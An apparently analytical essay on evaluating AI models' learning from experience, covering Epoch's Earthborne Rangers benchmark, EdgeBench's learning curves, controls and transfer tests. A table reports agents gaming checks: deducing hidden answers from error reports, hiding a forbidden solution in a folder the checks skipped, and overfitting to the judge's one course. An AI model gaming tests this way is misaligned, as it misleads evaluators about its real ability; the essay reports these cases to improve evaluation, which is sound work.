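But the guide was less of an answer key than Epoch had thought. On 27 July, Epoch replaced it with one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to a high score, and the models improved more than they had with the first guide. So the models could use some notes much better than others, and their own notes were probably a bigger part of the problem than the first experiment suggested.

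The second guide also has a weakness, because it tests whether a model can follow a list of steps, which is easier than applying general advice to a position it hasn't seen. An evaluator could write guides at several levels of detail, from a single principle to a full list of moves, and find the least detailed one that still helps. This would show how much of the learning the model can do for itself.

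### From no learning to some

Epoch's launch report compared late games with early ones. The July update added a control, described in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, in which the model plays only two games and must score as high as it can from the start. The learning score is the best score from the last two games of a full run minus the best score from the two control games. The model can still carry notes from the first control game to the second, so the learning score mainly measures the value of eight more games of practice.

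In July, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten games than with two in one experimental setting, and other leading models completed two or three more. Epoch changed the prompt and other details between July and October, but full runs and controls use the same setup, so the changes are unlikely to explain the whole rise. Runs of 18 games added little beyond runs of ten, and Epoch dropped the longer runs in September.

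Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch, thought it understated what models could learn. Agents filled their notes with anecdotes and left contradictions in them. The auditors suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before the harness condensed their context. Epoch declined both suggestions because it wanted to know how well models manage their notes and context unaided. That choice is reasonable for measuring products as they are, but a model that scores poorly might still learn much better in a more helpful harness.

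### One card

In September, GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in the game on more than half its attempts, according to Epoch AI's page of Benjamin Ou's reports. It exploited a single card that makes much of the game's planning unnecessary, including managing fatigue and travelling efficiently. Earlier models had used the card without taking full advantage of it. Epoch removed the card on 22 September.

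Was finding the card learning? Astra might have seen how powerful it was while reading the card database, before playing at all. That would be good reasoning, but it wouldn't be learning from experience. It might have noticed during practice that games with the card went unusually well. Or it might have picked up something about the game in training. A perfect score in the last two games is compatible with all three, but other evidence could separate them:

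- If Astra exploits the card fully in its first game, practice didn't teach it to. If it uses the card weakly for five games and then builds a deck around it, practice probably did.
- If two games produce as many perfect scores as ten, the extra practice added nothing.
- If Astra's notes record a comparison between games with and without the card, an evaluator can delete that passage and see whether its play gets worse.
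- If the evaluator weakens the card and gives its power to another with a new name, a model that only remembers the old card will fail. A model that knows how to look for such cards will find the new one.

Even if Astra did learn from practice, the score can't show what it learned. It might have learned to use this card, which is useless in any other game, or to look for a card that removes a cost altogether, which could be useful in many.

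There is a good argument for banning the card. When it is allowed, a score mostly reflects whether the player found one trick, and measures little of the other skills the designers wanted to test. But the best human player in Epoch's study used the same card, and Epoch accepts that the approach is legitimate. Employers would also value a new recruit who found an honest shortcut that everyone else had missed. Changing the rules after seeing who won is risky too. Epoch reduced that risk by testing several other leading models without the card, and found no significant effect on their scores. It also plans to keep running new models with the card allowed, which seems the best solution if it publishes both results.

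### Learning the test instead of the task

Some tricks are much less legitimate. *EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the second July benchmark, lists several that agents found while researchers at the Chinese company ByteDance were developing the benchmark's tasks.

| Task | What the agent did | Its score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the flow of a fluid | Worked out the hidden answers from the error reports on more than 400 submissions | 1.000 | 0.165 for the best physical model |
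| Write a program-synthesis tool | Put a forbidden solution in a folder that the checks skipped | 0.980 | 0.121 for the best legitimate attempt |
| Make a simulated robot walk | Tuned the robot to the one random course the judge used | 301.5 | about 12 on average over 100 other courses |
| Play the game NetHack | Made its play more random and kept the best of 311 results | 1,501 | 484 on average |

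The fluid agent used feedback very effectively to learn the contents of the answer key, and a plot of its scores would have looked like excellent learning. The researchers revised or removed the affected tasks, limited how often agents can submit, and now test random tasks on several hidden versions.

Developers can also adapt to a benchmark, deliberately or not. Ou and Burnham interpreted July's flat scores as a sign that models remain limited by their training, and thought that focused training could probably improve play at this and similar games. A later rise could therefore mean either that models became better at learning or that companies trained them on more games. Epoch's results for Slay the Spire, another card-based game, are ambiguous in the same way. In *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel*, Ou and Chen (2026) report that leading models could barely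 beat the game a few months earlier. The best now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Newer models could improve this quickly without learning anything from one game to the next.

The control can separate some of these cases. Suppose an old model completes six objectives with or without practice. If a new model completes twelve either way, it plays better but is no better at learning. If it completes six without practice and twelve with it, it is better at learning this game. Its developer might still have taught it how to learn card games in particular, and only a different kind of task could test whether the improvement extends beyond them.

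Selective reporting can have a similar effect without any training. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of three points, the best of five runs will be, on average, about 3.5 points above the true mean.

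### EdgeBench's smooth curve

Unlike a benchmark built on a single game, EdgeBench has 134 tasks from six families, and each allows at least 12 hours of work. Human experts took an average of 57 hours on the tasks with recorded times. The agent works on a program, a proof or a report, tests it locally, and submits versions to a judge that returns scores or comments. Each of five models attempted every task three times.

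| Tasks | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, after 2 hours | 39.0 | 36.8 | 29.7 | 26.0 | 23.3 |
| All, after 12 hours | 51.3 | 48.4 | 39.3 | 37.4 | 31.0 |
| Software | 67.4 | 65.0 | 54.1 | 50.9 | 43.0 |
| Maths | 55.0 | 50.0 | 40.8 | 24.6 | 14.1 |
| Science | 48.5 | 44.3 | 33.5 | 33.8 | 30.0 |
| Professional work | 47.0 | 45.7 | 38.8 | 43.5 | 37.0 |
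| Games | 39.3 | 39.1 | 29.0 | 29.3 | 16.9 |
| Optimisation | 36.5 | 33.6 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 21.5 |

The last six rows give scores after 12 hours. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score follows a curve that rises quickly and then flattens:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when the curve reaches half that ceiling, and β sets the curve's steepness. With a ceiling of 56, a midpoint of 46 minutes and a β of 0.87, the formula reproduces all the published two-hourly scores for Opus 4.8 to within half a point. At six hours, for example, the formula gives 48.0 and the model scored 48.1.

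Zhu and colleagues also offer an explanation. If x is the share of the reachable score that the agent already has, then

dx ÷ d(ln t) = βx(1 − x)

The rate of progress depends on the fraction of the task the agent has finished, x, because finished work helps with the rest. It also depends on the fraction left, 1 − x. The model uses the logarithm of time because each harder step takes several times as much searching as the last. It assumes that progress on any part of the task helps about equally with any other part, which is false if the rest of the task can't proceed until one difficult step is done.

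The fit has an average R² of 0.998, where 1 would mean the curve passes through every point. This is weaker evidence for a law of learning than it looks, because the curve tracks the best score so far, which can't fall, and averages hundreds of attempts. Almost any smooth rising curve fits such data well. A straight line against the logarithm of time, fitted to the six published scores from the second hour onwards, has an R² of 0.97 for Opus 4.8 and 0.99 for GPT-5.5. In the researchers' own comparison, three other S-shaped formulas had typical errors of 0.40 points, compared with 0.39 for theirs. They acknowledge that they can't tell from the data which formula is right, and prefer theirs because of the explanation behind it.

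From the first six and a half hours, the curve predicted the rest of each model's average to within about a point, so an evaluator might be able to run shorter tests.

### What the average hides

An average score can rise smoothly even when an agent learns each task in a sudden jump. Suppose each of ten tasks requires one crucial idea, which takes the agent's score from 0 to 100, and the agent has one such idea every hour. Its average score rises by a steady ten points an hour. ByteDance Seed's announcement *EdgeBench* (2026) shows some curves that climb steadily, some that level off early, and others that stay flat for hours before a breakthrough. In one task, GPT-5.5 reconstructed a gravitational-wave signal and raised its score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours, but only 27 of its 224 submissions improved its best score by at least 0.1 points.

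Because the curve shows the best score so far, it also doesn't show when an agent makes its solution worse. An agent that finds a good solution in the third hour and ruins it in the fifth keeps the score from the third hour.

Averaging over families can also hide large weaknesses. GLM-5.1 finished within two points of GPT-5.4 overall, but it was about five points ahead in professional work and 16 behind in maths. Since software and science supply 75 of the 134 tasks and games supply eight, the overall score reflects little of how a model does on games. Broader measures can hide weaknesses in the same way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's index of general capability, but trailed Fable by 164 to 167 in software engineering.

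The final scores also include skill the models had from the start. Opus 4.8 reached half its highest score in under an hour, probably more because of its training than because of feedback. After the second hour, GPT-5.5 gained 11.6 points and GLM-5.1 gained 11.4, although they finished 11 points apart.

Zhu and colleagues try to remove this head start when they measure learning speed. They chose 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, roughly seven points, and measured how much each model gained in two hours. The gain grew about eightfold in 221 days, from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Across leading models, the trend is for the gain to double about every three months.

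Newer models did get better at using feedback on these tasks, since a larger share of their submissions improved on the previous best. But a single result could change the doubling time substantially. If the earliest model gained two points on average, gaining 50 more points in all three runs of one task would have added 2.8 points to that average and more than doubled its measured speed. The trend also can't continue for long because scores stop at 100, so a model that gains 30 points in two hours can double that only once. Gains after the first attempt may also reflect programming skill, because a stronger programmer will get further in two hours even without learning anything from the judge's comments.

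### Improving one piece of work

The best evidence of learning in EdgeBench comes from a smaller experiment. Opus 4.8 spent 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, either in one continuous run or in six two-hour attempts that each started from scratch. The continuous runs averaged 43.0, while the best of the six attempts averaged 36.1, so having more chances to get lucky can't explain all the improvement.

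But the continuous run kept its files as well as its memory. If a program takes five hours to write, no two-hour attempt can finish it, however much the agent remembers. Some of the 6.9-point difference therefore comes from continuing work on the same files. A third version could keep the files and erase the agent's context and notes every two hours, which would show how much of the difference depends on what the agent had learned.

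An agent that improves its work on one task may not have learned anything it can use on another. Suppose the refund agent spends 12 hours improving a shop's fraud filter, which goes from catching 40% of fraud to catching 70%. To find out whether the agent has also become better at building filters, the evaluator would have to give it a second shop with an untouched filter. If the agent gets the second filter to 70% in four hours with its notes and in ten without them, it has learned something that applies to other shops. EdgeBench never makes this comparison, because each task starts afresh, and the theory behind its curve assumes that tasks don't affect one another.

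This may also explain why Opus 4.8 improved so much on EdgeBench but not at Earthborne Rangers. An agent on EdgeBench can keep its best program and change one part of it. A board game starts again with a full deck and a shuffled draw, so the agent can carry over only the lessons it has learned. EdgeBench's judge can also often identify which part of a piece of work is weak, while losing a game doesn't show which of a hundred decisions was wrong.

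The 134 tasks vary, but they all provide this helpful feedback. An agent that has learned to submit, read the score and keep the best version can do this in all six families, but few jobs provide a score on demand. Findings about how to run a model may also depend on the tasks. On EdgeBench, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000. On EBR-bench, it scored 3.4 percentage points higher when the harness condensed its context at 250,000 tokens than when the harness waited until the window was nearly full.

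### Testing on work the system hasn't seen

One remedy is to hide whole families of tasks from developers. Private tasks from a familiar family help against memorised answers, but they don't show whether learning extends to a new kind of work. The number of families then limits what an evaluator can conclude, just as the number of runs did when she compared two systems. On Continual Learning Bench, the best system's normalised gains ranged from 3% to 71% across six sequences. The 3.6-point margin of error on its average applies only to those six. If they were a random sample of all the kinds of work that interest her, the margin for the average over all that work would be about 25 points either way. Adding new kinds of work would reduce that margin far more than adding tasks to each sequence.

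The 2025 paper *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* measures general capability by combining results from many benchmarks, since each gives only a narrow picture and soon becomes too easy. Researchers could combine learning gains in the same way, but few benchmarks report them with a control.

Renewing existing tasks takes less work than inventing new task families. Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench* adds new tools, skills and helper agents to the harness in stages, using 802 tasks in 17 streams. It then tests whether an agent can still do its old tasks and whether its stored experience remains useful. In the worst case, adding helper agents produced a backward transfer of −34.7%, although the model hadn't changed. This kind of renewal reveals when an agent's lessons work only with earlier tools, but not when a developer has trained on the format, because the new tasks still look like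 the old ones. It also breaks comparisons over time unless the evaluator runs some of the same systems on both versions, as Epoch did when it removed the card.

A test of transfer between domains addresses the question more directly. The evaluator could let an agent play Earthborne Rangers ten times, then give it an unfamiliar card game along with its notes from the first, and compare it with a copy that has no notes. Facts about fatigue wouldn't help, but a lesson such as "try several decks before settling on one" might. Replacing the second game with a database or a refund desk would then show how far the benefit extends. The effect would probably be small, so measuring it would take many runs, and it may be negative. In the experiment with household tasks and ScienceWorld, earlier experience helped one memory system and badly hurt another.

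None of these tests replaces real work. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 under the standard harness rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, but the organisers warned that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI research, based on early evidence.

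Those checks concern how well models work, but a company would also need a control to find out whether its agent learns on the job. The shop could send each refund at random either to the agent with its notes or to a copy without any, and compare the results after three months. This would measure the gain on real work without a benchmark. However, the shop would have to accept some badly handled refunds, and the result would apply mainly to similar shops. If several companies did the same, researchers could check whether the systems that gain the most on benchmarks also gain the most at work.

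### Capabilities gained after release

Before releasing a model, developers test it for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons or attack computer networks. Ou and Burnham point out that learning would make these tests less conclusive, because a system could gain such capabilities afterwards. A pre-release test normally starts with an empty memory. Suppose a system completes 10% of a set of network attacks and passes because its developer's limit is 20%. If six months of notes then raise its score to 30%, it exceeds the limit without any change to its weights.

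In July 2026, results from one board game made this problem seem distant. October's learning scores make it harder to dismiss. The narrowness of the tests also matters, because a system that can't learn a card game might still learn to attack networks, where an agent can often see immediately whether an attempt worked.

An evaluator can respond by measuring improvement directly on the dangerous tasks. She gives the system several rounds of practice with its notes and compares its final score with the developer's limit. She can also plant notes written by experts to estimate what the system could do after much more practice than she can run. This estimate can be too low if the notes are poor, as Epoch's correction showed, because its first guide made the models look less able to use good notes than they were. Since she can't know how helpful a future user's harness will be, she should test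 with the best one available.

Testing would also have to continue after release, because one user's system can spend months acquiring a skill, and thousands of others can then copy its notes. Regular testing might catch a gradual rise, but some gains come suddenly, so a system could be far more capable a month after passing a retest. Earlier models had played with the same powerful card as Astra without discovering what it could do, and some agents on EdgeBench made no progress for hours before a breakthrough.
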